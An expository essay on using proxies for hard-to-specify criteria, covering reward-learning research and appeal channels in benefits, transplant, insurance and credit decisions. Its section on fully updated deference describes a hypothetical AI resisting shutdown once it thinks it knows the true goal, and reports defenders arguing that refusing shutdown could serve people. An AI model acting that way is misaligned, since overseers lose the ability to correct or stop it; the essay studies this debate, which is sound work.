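Several proxies are more informative than one. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let people write a separate reward for each training environment, then inferred a single criterion that would explain all of them. In studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people took 51.4% less time on average than when writing one reward for all the environments, and the shortfall from the best possible behavior in new environments was 69.8% smaller. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. A city could similarly ask officials in the town and the hills to write their own rules, since an official in the hills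 is unlikely to forget about leaky walls.

The system can also ask the designer questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a test list. The assistant never chooses an overnight flight by mistake during testing, so she forgets to penalize them, and it later books one because it is cheaper.

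Inverse reward design alone can't fix this, because Alice's reward shows only that the $7 flight was the best on the list. In the active version, Alice chooses between two rewards, one that would select a $6 overnight flight and one that would select an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favorite, but her choice of the $8 flight shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

The system picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

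gain = H[answer] − E[H[answer | true reward]]

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favors questions whose answers the system can't predict. The second rules out questions whose answers the system could barely predict even if it knew what Alice wanted.

In simulations, as few as five answers to small, randomly chosen questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing the questions by information gain improved the results further. However, the simulated designers made exactly the kind of errors the method assumes, and Mindermann and colleagues leave tests with real designers to future work. The questions also can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, so they would not help with Alice's lava.

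### Several classifiers for the same labels

A classifier has a similar problem when its training data fit more than one rule. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of training photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A model that recognizes animals and one that recognizes backgrounds both score 100% on these photographs. One labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which model is right, but ordinary training produces only one of them, and nobody notices that another rule also fit the data.

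DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to predict the training labels correctly. The developer also supplies unlabeled examples from the setting where the model will be used, and training pushes the heads' predictions on these to be statistically independent. Rewarding independence works better than rewarding disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would disagree with it everywhere while relying on the same feature. The system then selects the examples on which the heads differ most for a person to label, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

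Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of birds. In the training set, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method on whichever combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained separately in the ordinary way. Labeling the examples on which the ordinary networks disagreed raised their score only to 36.0%, because both had learned much the same rule. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis outscored two other methods that used 128. On a standard set of celebrity photographs, DivDis scored 55.0%, while another method tuned with information about the groups scored 81.1%.

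For the grant, the labeled examples are the town's files and the unlabeled ones are new applications from the hills. One head might learn income and the other income together with insulation, so the two would disagree about the teacher. Their disagreements would point to stone houses without anyone having to name the missing condition first, as a dedicated test set requires. Caseworkers could visit a few of these homes before the city refuses anyone.

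The results depend heavily on the choice of unlabeled examples. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that one version of DivDis recovered the true rule when the misleading feature was unrelated to the right answer in the unlabeled data, while a rival method needed data in which the feature pointed to the wrong answer. If the application form has no question about insulation, no head can use that information, and all of them may confidently reject the teacher's application.

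A system can also *abstain*, leaving a case for a person to decide. The grant office could use the model's decision wherever the heads agree and send the rest to caseworkers. If one head tracks income and the other tracks need perfectly, this sends 100 of the town's 10,000 applications to caseworkers and 3,000 of the hill district's. The office may not be able to keep that up for long, so it will be tempted to keep whichever head does best on the first few visits and discard the other. The model would then have a single rule again, and there would be no disagreement to flag new cases for a person to check.

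### Assistants that learn while they work

In an *assistance game*, an assistant keeps learning about the criterion while it helps a person. The two act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on, so the assistant benefits from watching, asking and accepting corrections. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with training on human feedback, which rewards an assistant for answers that merely look good to a rater. In an assistance game, the assistant gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the person's actual goal.

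Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible houses. Standard reinforcement learning produced assistants that built almost nothing, because most early guesses were wrong and lost points. Their method trains a network to predict the plan and the person's next moves, then uses these predictions to choose what to do. With a simulated partner, an assistant trained this way built 26% of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper built 3%. People rated the first assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7, and a human expert's at 4.0. When a wall was too high and someone broke one of the extra blocks, the first assistant removed the rest.

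This method needs an accurate model of how people behave. Laidlaw and colleagues based theirs on 18 recorded sessions with five people. They could also score the assistant during training because they knew the plan for every house, but nobody has an equivalent plan for "affordable heating".

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same framework to language models, without any training. Its method, REVOIR, has a model write several guesses about what the user wants and weigh them against the conversation. The model then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if it expects the answer to improve its final action enough to justify taking the user's time. This may rule out the question that would reduce uncertainty most. For example, learning whether the teacher burns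 oil or gas might remove a lot of uncertainty without changing whether the city should pay.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated kitchen tasks in which users had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of earlier users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. On a separate test with ambiguous questions, REVOIR relied more on corrections when users could give them after seeing an answer.

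Ordinary reasoning models handled this trade-off poorly. When given more time to think, they asked for very little clarification and seemed to spend the time refining an answer to their first interpretation. All these tests used simulated users, so we don't yet know how well REVOIR works with people who are vague or change their minds.

More capable models are not necessarily better at knowing when to ask. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured how sure models were when they settled on an interpretation of a user's task. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model ranked the right task higher than the smaller one did, but it was also confidently wrong more often. The share of such errors rose from 4.8% to 17.9% on command-line tasks and from 7.4% to 16.8% on professional work tasks. A rule to ask when unsure would not lead the model to ask in those cases.

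### When the system has nothing left to learn

Uncertainty about the criterion seems to offer a further safeguard. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that treats its estimate of what people want as fallible has a reason to let them switch it off. An objection associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, is that this reason disappears once the robot has learned all it can.

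Suppose an AI thinks people have one of three goals. It starts pursuing the first, sees its programmers reach for the off switch, and concludes that the goal must be the second or the third. The best compromise between those two would score 50 out of 100 on whichever is right. If the AI shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves and score 60, so shutting down is better.

But the AI could also avoid being switched off, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal far better than they could. If this would score 95, the AI will resist being switched off. It may resist from the start, because it can foresee that it will later learn which goal is right.

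Arbital argues that if designers tried to prevent this by making the AI believe it can't learn the goal from watching people, they would undermine its reason to defer to them. The AI has a reason to let people take over only if it expects their behavior to follow the right goal, and if it expects that, it can learn about the goal from their behavior. If the AI can never resolve some of its uncertainty about the goal, it will eventually average over the remaining possibilities and act as if it had one fixed goal.

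Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is uncertain about the color, so people can tell it "red", but nothing they say will change its goal of making paperclips.

In an exchange published there, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped develop inverse reward design, replied that an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. Russell added that a small error might not matter much, because if the AI's final goal still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be much better off than without its help. Yudkowsky answered that the AI can stop asking without being certain, because it stops when further evidence is no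 longer worth gathering. He expects every learning rule that anyone can now state to end up far from what people value.

Some defenders of the approach go further than Russell. They argue that if the true criterion is among the AI's hypotheses and the AI has learned it, switching the AI off would be a mistake, and refusing to be switched off would serve people's own goals. They see deference as a distraction from the real problem, which is a badly chosen set of hypotheses.

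That seems the better diagnosis, but it removes much of the design's appeal. Designers who could not write down the criterion hoped that an uncertain system would at least accept correction. If the system keeps accepting correction only when its hypotheses include the criterion and its learning rule can find it, the designers still have to solve most of the original problem. Uncertainty may still be useful in the meantime, because a system with a lot left to learn has good reason to ask questions and accept correction. That period could be long enough for researchers to improve their models of what people want.

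### When the criterion is not among the hypotheses

A much simpler system can also stop responding to new evidence. Suppose the grant office's model has only two hypotheses, that the city wants an income limit of €20,000 or one of €25,000. It queries officials about 100 households with incomes between the two. The officials decide based on heating, approving the 60 households in leaky homes and refusing the other 40. The model's assumed error rate for officials is 20%, so each approval multiplies the odds of the higher limit by 0.8/0.2 = 4 and each refusal divides them by 4. The odds end up at 4^20, or about a trillion to one, in favor of €25,000.

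The model is now almost certain, but it is wrong about 40 of the 100 households. It treats those refusals as mistakes by the officials. One more objection from an official would only divide the odds by 4.

Mindermann and colleagues also found in simulations that when the true reward depended on combinations of features but the system considered only simple weighted sums, it became confident and still made poor decisions in new environments. Assumptions about how people reveal their wishes can fail in the same way. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) point out that the standard models linking behavior to preferences are all far simpler than real people. They work out how far someone's behavior can depart from each model before the system draws false conclusions about what the person wants.

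An auditor can sometimes detect the fault by checking how well the best hypothesis fits. Under the grant model's best hypothesis, about 20 answers in 100 should be wrong, but 40 have to be counted as wrong, which is five standard deviations too many. This is good evidence that both hypotheses are wrong. The check has to be separate from the model's comparison of the two hypotheses, because the trillion-to-one odds only measure how much better one fits than the other. A person then has to look at the 40 households, notice the insulation, and add it to the model.

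Treating a proxy as evidence therefore lets a system learn from any fact on which its hypotheses disagree. This is an improvement over maximizing the proxy, and it would have prompted a question about the teacher. It doesn't help with a consideration that none of the hypotheses includes, and the system gives no sign that one is missing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that a shutdown button should work even if the designers made critical errors in the system's prior or reward. It proposes a small, separately verified module that can override the system even when the rest of the design is wrong. For a benefits model, the equivalent is an official who can overturn a decision whether or not the model's estimates change.

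## Appeals and exceptions in agencies and hospitals

An official who can overturn a model's decision also needs a way to learn what the model missed. An *exception channel* is a procedure that lets evidence outside the proxy change a decision. Agencies and hospitals ran such channels long before they used models, and their records show what the channels take to run and how they fail.

### A list that became the definition of disability

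The U.S. Supreme Court case *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990) concerned Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a program that makes monthly payments to people with little money who are elderly, blind or disabled. Under the 1972 statute, an adult was disabled if a medical condition prevented "any substantial gainful activity", which roughly means any real job. The criterion for a child was an impairment "of comparable severity".

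The proxy was a set of medical descriptions called the listings, 125 for adults and another 57 for children. The listings sped up approvals for adults, because anyone whose condition matched one got benefits without further questions. Adults whose conditions didn't match could still show that they were unable to work, given their age, education and experience, and about a quarter of adult claimants qualified at this later stage. Children had no later stage. The agency refused a child's claim if the medical findings did not match or equal a listing, so the listings served as the complete definition of disability for children.

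The list had large gaps. The growth listing required both a sustained fall of more than 25 percentiles in height and a bone age more than two standard deviations below average. A child whose bone age narrowly missed the cut-off didn't qualify, however far the child's height percentile had fallen. A child who narrowly missed both the growth listing and the IQ cut-off didn't qualify either, because the agency compared each child with the most similar listing and disregarded the overall effect on the child's life. Autism, Down's syndrome and muscular dystrophy had no specific listings. The agency had also made the listings stricter than the statute, because for adults they only had to identify the obvious cases.

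Brian Zebley, who brought the case, had congenital brain damage, developmental delay, eye problems and a musculoskeletal impairment. The agency refused his claim. Some other children it refused won benefits for the same impairment at 18, when the adult test applied.

The agency conceded that the listings missed some children who met the statutory standard, but it argued that nothing else was practicable. Because children don't work, it said, officials had no equivalent of an adult's ability to work to assess and could only compare medical findings.

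The Court held, seven to two, that the regulations contradicted the statute. It reasoned that officials could ask how an impairment affected walking, washing, dressing, school and play, and that this was no harder than asking whether an adult could do any job in the national economy. The agency already used similar questions in some of its listings and when deciding whether to end a child's benefits. The Court added that a longer and more generous list would not be enough, because no "fixed, finite set of medical criteria" could cover every combination of conditions and its effect on a particular child.

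Justice White's dissent argued that Congress had not defined "comparable severity", so the Court should have deferred to any permissible reading by the agency. White also thought the medical focus made sense because adult benefits replace lost wages, whereas Congress meant children's benefits to help with special expenses such as home health care. If the list missed a disabled child, the family could file a claim, appeal and go to court. Individual assessments would take money from the same limited funds that paid for benefits, in a program that handled more than 100,000 child claims a year.

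Individual appeals were a weak remedy for the gaps in the list, though the dissent was right that the phrase was vague. Under the agency's binding rulings, staff could not base a finding of equivalence on a child's overall functional impairment. If a family appealed within the agency, their claim would therefore have been judged against the same list, and only a court could have considered the evidence that the list left out. The majority saw no reason why each child should have to bring a separate lawsuit over a fault that affected whole categories of children.

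### Six years of individual assessments

The Social Security Administration spent the spring of 1990 consulting specialists in pediatrics, child psychology and special education, along with groups representing disabled children. The resulting *Supplemental Security Income; Determining Disability for a Child Under Age 18* (1991) gave every child who did not qualify under the listings an individual functional assessment. Officials rated the child in areas such as communication, motor skills and social skills. Moderate limitations in three areas would usually qualify a child, as would a marked limitation in one area and a moderate one in another. The agency also had to reopen refusals going back to 1980, an estimated 550,000 claims, according to the Social Security Advisory Board's *SSAB Statement*.

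Many children who would previously have received nothing now qualified. GAO's *New Functional Assessments for Children Raise Eligibility Questions* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, counted 646,000 children added to the program between February 1991 and September 1994. About 219,000 of them qualified through the individual assessment. Their benefits would cost around $1 billion a year if all received the maximum. The law as the Court read it had promised benefits to disabled children all along, so it would be unfair to treat that sum as the cost of making exceptions.

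The number of children receiving SSI nearly tripled between 1990 and 1995, from about 309,000 to 917,000. The Congressional Research Service's *PRWORA at 30* (2026) attributes the growth to *Zebley* and three other causes: broader listings for mental impairments, a legal duty to find eligible children, and rising child poverty. Officials still denied many claims under the new assessment. They approved 38% of child claims before the new rules, 56% in the first two years after, and 32% in 1994.

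The assessments were inconsistent, however. If a child got into fights at school, an official had to decide whether this was a limitation in social skills, personal behavior or both, and counting it twice made the child seem more impaired. The official then had to tell a weak "moderate" from a strong one. At national training sessions that GAO staff attended in 1994, experienced officials rated the same case files and disagreed on every case. Sometimes the majority disagreed with the agency's own experts.

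Those experts had re-examined 325 awards for behavioral and learning disorders, most of them based on individual assessments. GAO calculated that about 13% of the awards went to children who were not impaired enough to qualify, and another 23% lacked sufficient documentation. The sample was not representative. It also contained only approved claims, so it could not reveal wrongful refusals.

Newspapers reported that parents were coaching children to misbehave. Investigators found little evidence of coaching in case files, though GAO thought its true extent was almost impossible to measure. GAO suggested that Congress could abolish the individual assessment and put better functional criteria into the listings.

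In August 1996 Congress abolished the assessment and replaced "comparable severity" with a stricter standard, "marked and severe functional limitations". Officials still had to consider functioning. Under the Social Security Administration's *Supplemental Security Income; Determining Disability for a Child Under Age 18* (1997), a child who matched no listing could qualify if the impairment was as serious in its effects as a listed one. Current rules define that level as marked limitations in two of six areas of functioning, or an extreme limitation in one.

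| Child who matches no listing medically | Before the ruling | 1991–1996 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate limitations in three areas | Refused | Usually approved | Refused |
| Marked limitation in one area, moderate in another | Refused | Usually approved | Refused |
| Marked limitations in two areas | Refused | Usually approved | Approved |

The agency first estimated that 135,000 children would lose benefits under the new law, and later reduced the figure to 100,000. Congress changed the criterion as well as the procedure, which matters to an auditor. Before 1996, a child with three moderate limitations could be a disagreement case, meaning that the child qualified under the statute but not under the list. Under the new statute, refusing that child is the intended result. The last row of the table shows that the channel survived in a narrower form, with a more definite standard.

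### Listening to someone with something new to say

An American court could compare the listings with a standard Congress had written, but English courts have had to deal with statutes that let an authority choose and give it no standard for choosing. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970, reported 1971), the House of Lords set out what such an authority must still do for an applicant.

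A 1966 act said that a government department "may" pay businesses grants toward new equipment, usually 20% of the cost. The department refused to pay for any item that cost less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. At 20%, the grant would have been about £4 per cylinder and more than £800,000 in total.

Lord Reid, who gave the main speech, saw nothing wrong with the limit. A department that handles many similar applications will develop a policy "so precise that it could well be called a rule". It may apply that policy as long as it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". It does not have to hold an oral hearing. The company lost on this point because officials had already considered its arguments carefully.

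The principle, which lawyers call the rule against *fettering discretion*, therefore guarantees that an applicant's case will be considered, but not that it will succeed. *Discretion restated*, a note by the law firm Capsticks, summarizes a later case in which the High Court found that an authority had broken the rule but refused a remedy because the applicant would very probably have lost anyway. The Court of Appeal allowed an appeal against that decision, saying that there are no factors that a decision-maker can refuse to hear about.

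Automation makes this rule easier to break. In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Lord Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, includes the rule among the requirements for government decisions and warns that automated decisions may become less responsive to individual circumstances. If the heating-grant model accepts only income and household size, it can't use the retired teacher's photograph of a damp stone wall. The city complies with the rule only if a person reads the letter and has the power to pay.

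The teacher also needs to know what the city has already considered. Sales points out that English law has no general duty to give reasons, although statutes and fairness often require them. Without reasons, an applicant can hardly tell which facts would be new.

### An appeals panel for liver transplants

The UK's National Appeals Panel is a small, expert channel for exceptions to the national criteria that determine which patients can join the waiting list for a liver. Since 2011, doctors have been able to ask the panel to admit a patient who does not meet the criteria. The panel decides only whether the patient joins the list. Those it admits wait under the ordinary allocation rules, including the Transplant Benefit Score for most patients.

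Each of the country's seven liver transplant centers has one vote, except the center that submitted the case. The chair can't vote. An appeal succeeds if at least four centers support it. Decisions on non-urgent cases normally take up to five working days, and if the centers have not reached consensus after seven days, the chair can make the decision. When a patient may die within days, the centers must reply within 12 hours, and the appeal also succeeds if no more than two of them object.

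The panel uses fallback conditions that apply to any diagnosis. It looks for a better than 50% chance of surviving five years after the transplant with an acceptable quality of life. It also looks for either a risk above 9% of dying from liver disease within a year without a transplant, or a poor quality of life that treatment hasn't helped and a transplant should improve. These thresholds are proxies too, and each center estimates the probabilities for its own patient. But they are much closer to the waiting list's purpose than a list of diagnoses. They also give the voters a common question, which is more guidance than officials had when they had to recognize a "good, solid" moderate limitation.

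Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals, about 15 a year. It approved 128 and declined 19, and centers withdrew the other two. All ten appeals for children succeeded. Of the 118 adults it approved, 95 received a transplant, and their survival was 98% after one year and 90% after five. According to NHS figures from 2025, the corresponding rates after a first, non-urgent adult transplant are about 95% and 83%.

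The comparison is encouraging but says little about whether the panel chose better than the standard criteria would have, because patients passed through several stages of selection before anyone measured their survival:

- Doctors chose which patients to put forward, and the chair screened the appeals.
- The panel looked for people who were likely to survive. Twelve of the 19 adults it declined had cancer.
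- Ten of the approved adults became too ill while waiting and left the list, so they do not count in the survival figures.

The transplanted adults were also fairly young, with a median age of 39. Of the adults approved, about 79% are known to have received a liver and lived for at least a year (0.805 × 0.98), which is a more relevant figure for a patient who has just won an appeal.

Among the patients who received transplants, failing the standard criteria did not mean a poor chance of survival. A hospital can therefore admit carefully chosen exceptions without expecting worse results. Nobody knows how the 19 declined adults would have done with a transplant, so the results can't show that the panel was right to refuse them. The results also don't show what happened to the people who would otherwise have received those 95 livers.

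### What the law now requires of algorithmic decisions

Recent law applies similar principles to algorithmic scores. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers cover older and disabled Americans in place of the government's own health plan. Since January 2024, federal rules have required these insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Before an insurer issues a denial on medical grounds, a physician or other suitable professional must review it.

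Under guidance from February 2024, an insurer may use software to help with a decision, but it can't stop paying for a nursing facility just because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave. Someone has to reassess the patient first. The government later proposed further rules specifically about AI but left them out of the final regulations it issued in April 2025 for the 2026 plan year.

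A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families of patients sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the estimates to override doctors and cut off care. They also alleged that managers pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth says the tool guides planning and doesn't make coverage decisions.

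In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. The judge also excused them from first completing Medicare's long appeals process, but did not rule on whether the allegations were true. The surviving claims rest on what the insurer promised its customers. Its documents had described coverage decisions as made by clinical staff and physicians, so the case may depend on who actually made them.

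Under European law, whether a score counts as an automated decision depends on how heavily the final decision relies on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there could be a gap in the woman's legal protection, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

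European data protection law allows such decisions only in certain circumstances, for example with the person's explicit consent. In most of these, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data affected the result. The European Commission proposed rewording the relevant article in November 2025, so an organization that relies on the details should check the current text.

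Auditors can apply the reasoning in the *SCHUFA* ruling to any system in which a person makes the final decision, including systems outside Europe, by checking how often that person overrides a low score. If staff follow the score in nearly every case, the decision is automated in practice, even if the office formally assigns it to a person.

### Who can put evidence forward

An appeals process will miss most mistakes if few people appeal. According to KFF, an American health research group, patients and doctors appealed only 11.7% of the requests for advance approval of treatment that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2023. Insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials.

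The 82% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed. Out of 1,000 denials, about 117 led to appeals and 96 of those succeeded. Nobody reviewed the other 883, so the share of all denials that would have failed a review could be anywhere from 10%, if all 883 were sound, to 98%, if none were. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. A reversal rate among so few people can't establish the error rate for everyone else either.

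In the hill district, the grant model wrongly refused 3,000 households. If 11.7% of them appealed and the city approved all their appeals, 351 households would get the grant and 2,649 would not. A manager who looked only at the appeals would see every mistake corrected.

The easiest place to start is the refusal letter, which should give the fact that decided the case, some evidence that could change the result, and instructions for sending it. If the letter reads "Your income is €23,000 and the limit is €20,000", the teacher can see that the letter about the stone walls would be new information. People other than the applicant should also be able to raise a case, since someone too ill or busy to appeal may have a doctor, relative or caseworker who would. The liver panel has the opposite weakness, because only transplant centers can submit appeals, and a patient whose doctors don't think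 of it cannot appeal.

The agency should also look for mistakes without waiting for an appeal. If the city visited 100 randomly chosen households that the model had refused and that hadn't appealed, it could estimate how many mistakes the appeals desk was missing. If it found a common cause, such as uninsulated walls, it should reopen every refusal that shares it. The Social Security Administration had to reopen a huge number of refusals after *Zebley*, and a city that checks every year will have far fewer to reopen.

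### Reviewers who follow the score

Reviewers need the original evidence, time to read it, and the authority to change the result without asking the team that built the model. They can't correct much if they see only the score, or if their employer punishes them for disagreeing with it. An insurer that sets staff a target for matching predicted stays undermines its own review, even if a doctor signs every denial. The liver panel's rule that the submitting center can't vote is a good model of independence. A benefits office could apply the same principle by keeping the official who made the first decision off the appeal.

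A reviewer who is well informed and free to overrule the score may still defer to it. For example, the doctors who reviewed referrals under the health score trained on costs did little to correct its bias. A low reversal rate doesn't show whether reviewers are deferring, because they would also reverse few decisions if the score were accurate.

The city could test its reviewers by giving two groups the same 50 appeals and showing only one group the model's verdict. Suppose the reviewers who can't see the verdict approve 20 and those who can see it approve eight. The verdict has then changed about a quarter of the decisions, though this doesn't show which group decided better. To find out, the city could add appeals from households whose needs it has already established by visiting them. The model should have been wrong in half of these cases and right in the other half, so that a reviewer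 who overturned everything wouldn't pass. If reviewers often defer to the model, they can write down their own view before they see its verdict.

### What to record, and when to change the proxy

An appeal file should contain the score, the version of the model that produced it, the evidence from outside the proxy, the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it. According to Sales, designers can program automated systems to leave a good audit trail, but the human part of the decision needs one just as much. In the Social Security review of awards to children, missing documentation was the most common problem. The agency responded by tightening the documentation requirements for awards based on three moderate limitations and giving every such decision a special code so that reviewers could pull samples.

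The office should log failed appeals as carefully as successful ones and follow both groups afterward where it can. The liver panel's good survival figures would be much more informative if they covered everyone who applied.

Agencies and hospitals can then use the reasons in the log to improve the proxy. The liver panel has repeatedly approved patients with certain conditions, including acute intermittent porphyria, a rare metabolic disease. There is a good case for adding such conditions to the standard criteria, which would spare patients the delay and doctors the paperwork. If the grant office keeps making exceptions for stone houses with electric heaters, it should add a question about walls and heating to the form.

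Before changing the form, the office should check its random sample of refusals, because the people who appeal may not be typical. Retired teachers may write persuasive letters about stone walls while tenants with broken boilers never write. A form revised only from appeals would then help the teachers but not the tenants. The office should also keep accepting appeals after the change, because no form can cover every case. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the listings partly because no extension of them could cover every child.

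Appeals also push the proxy only towards being more generous. The student on €9,000 whose rent includes heating will not complain about receiving the grant. The 1994 Social Security study had the opposite bias because it examined only approvals, so it could only find reasons to be stricter. An office that wants to know whether its rule is too strict or too generous has to draw a random sample from both approvals and denials.

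## Deciding when a case should override the proxy

Anyone who hears appeals needs to know how much evidence should be enough to set the proxy aside. The income limit has no effect if the city pays whenever a letter is moving, but officials who never accept any evidence are again treating the limit as the definition of need. The case for keeping exceptions rare is stronger than the failures described so far suggest, because proxies that work well seldom lead to lawsuits or journal articles.

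### Following a rule when it gives the wrong answer

Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a rule as a generalization that people have entrenched. A minimum driving age of 16 rests on the generalization that younger people drive irresponsibly, which is false of some 15-year-olds. An official who treats the age as a rule of thumb will license a careful 15-year-old, because the point was to have responsible drivers, while one who treats it as a rule will refuse, even though the refusal does nothing for road safety. For Schauer, a rule exists only where people accept some wrong answers like this. In *United States v. Locke*, a badly drafted statute required a filing "before December 31". The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held them to the literal words.

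Schauer thinks the value of predictability, the usual reason given for following a rule even when it produces a bad result, is often overstated. His own first reason is distrust of the decider, because officials who are free to depart from a rule also make mistakes. A procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand is better than one that makes ten, even if each of the six looks indefensible. Rejecting the rule because of one bad case is like throwing a double six on the first try and concluding that a total of twelve is more likely than seven.

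The second reason concerns who has the authority to set the rule. Congress might be able to choose a better minimum age for senators than the Constitution's 30, but most people would deny that it has the authority to change it. If the city's councilors chose the income limit knowing that it would miss some cold homes, an official who pays the retired teacher anyway has overruled them. But if the councilors voted money for people who can't afford heating and officials devised the limit themselves, the argument supports paying the teacher, much as it supported the children in *Zebley*.

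Equal treatment is a separate argument for the income limit. Two teachers with the same income and the same stone walls could get different answers depending on who reads their letters. This danger is real, as the Social Security officials who disagreed on every practice case show. But the income limit guarantees equal treatment only for households with equal incomes, so two equally cold households on €19,000 and €21,000 always get different answers.

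Schauer thinks American law mostly treats rules as presumptions, and does not conclude that they should always be followed. A judge follows the rule unless a quick look, short of a full inquiry, reveals a very strong reason not to. Schauer raises the objection that nobody can know whether such a reason exists without examining everything, and answers it only tentatively. An office can make the quick look workable by listing the kinds of fact that would justify an inspection and checking each letter for them.

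The official and the city may also reasonably want different things. An official who is convinced that the teacher qualifies has good reason to pay. The city has equally good reason to forbid it, because it has to plan for all the occasions on which officials will be convinced and wrong. (The dispute over whether a fully informed AI should still let people switch it off has much the same structure.)

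### Deciding in advance or case by case

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the two approaches by cost. Officials decide what a rule such as "under €20,000" covers before any case arrives, and what a standard such as "cannot afford to heat" covers when one does. Rules usually cost more to create, and standards cost more to apply, so the choice depends largely on how often the question comes up.

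Suppose it costs €200,000 to research a good income limit and €5 to apply it to each file. A bare standard costs €20,000 to draft, but someone has to visit each home, at €95 a visit. The rule becomes cheaper after 2,000 files. For the town's 10,000 applicants, it would cost €250,000 and the standard €970,000. But researching a rule for households heated by a company's computers would be wasteful if only one ever applies.

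Kaplow also separates when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A rule can be complicated, for example by setting one limit for insulated homes and a higher one for leaky homes with electric heaters. Writing common exceptions into the rule leaves individual judgment for the rare cases.

### The broken leg

In the 1950s, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a rare case. A formula based on a professor's habits predicts that the professor will almost certainly go to the movies tonight. But the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they rarely appear in the data.

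The broken-leg example works because anyone can verify the injury and its effect is nearly certain. An impression that the professor seemed tired is harder to verify, and its effect is less certain. Meehl warned that people who are allowed to override a formula make exceptions far too often, and so spoil more correct predictions than they fix wrong ones.

A lot of evidence shows that unaided judgment does worse than a formula. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, described by Grove and Meehl (1996), college counselors predicted students' grades no better than a simple equation, despite having more information. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and people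 in only 6% to 16%.

These studies mostly compare a formula alone with a person alone, so they leave open how well a person would do by starting from the formula and occasionally departing from it. Later reviews also suggest that people are good at collecting information but weaker at combining it. An office could therefore have a caseworker record the condition of the walls and use a rule to determine how much weight that condition gets.

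### Judges and managers who overrode a score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides a more direct test, using 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The law required the judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before the case ended. An algorithm scored that risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

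The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Comparing raw misconduct rates would be misleading, because a lenient judge releases riskier people and nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges who released different shares of defendants were seeing similar people. The researchers used the change in misconduct as judges released more defendants to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given score had gone free.

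Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

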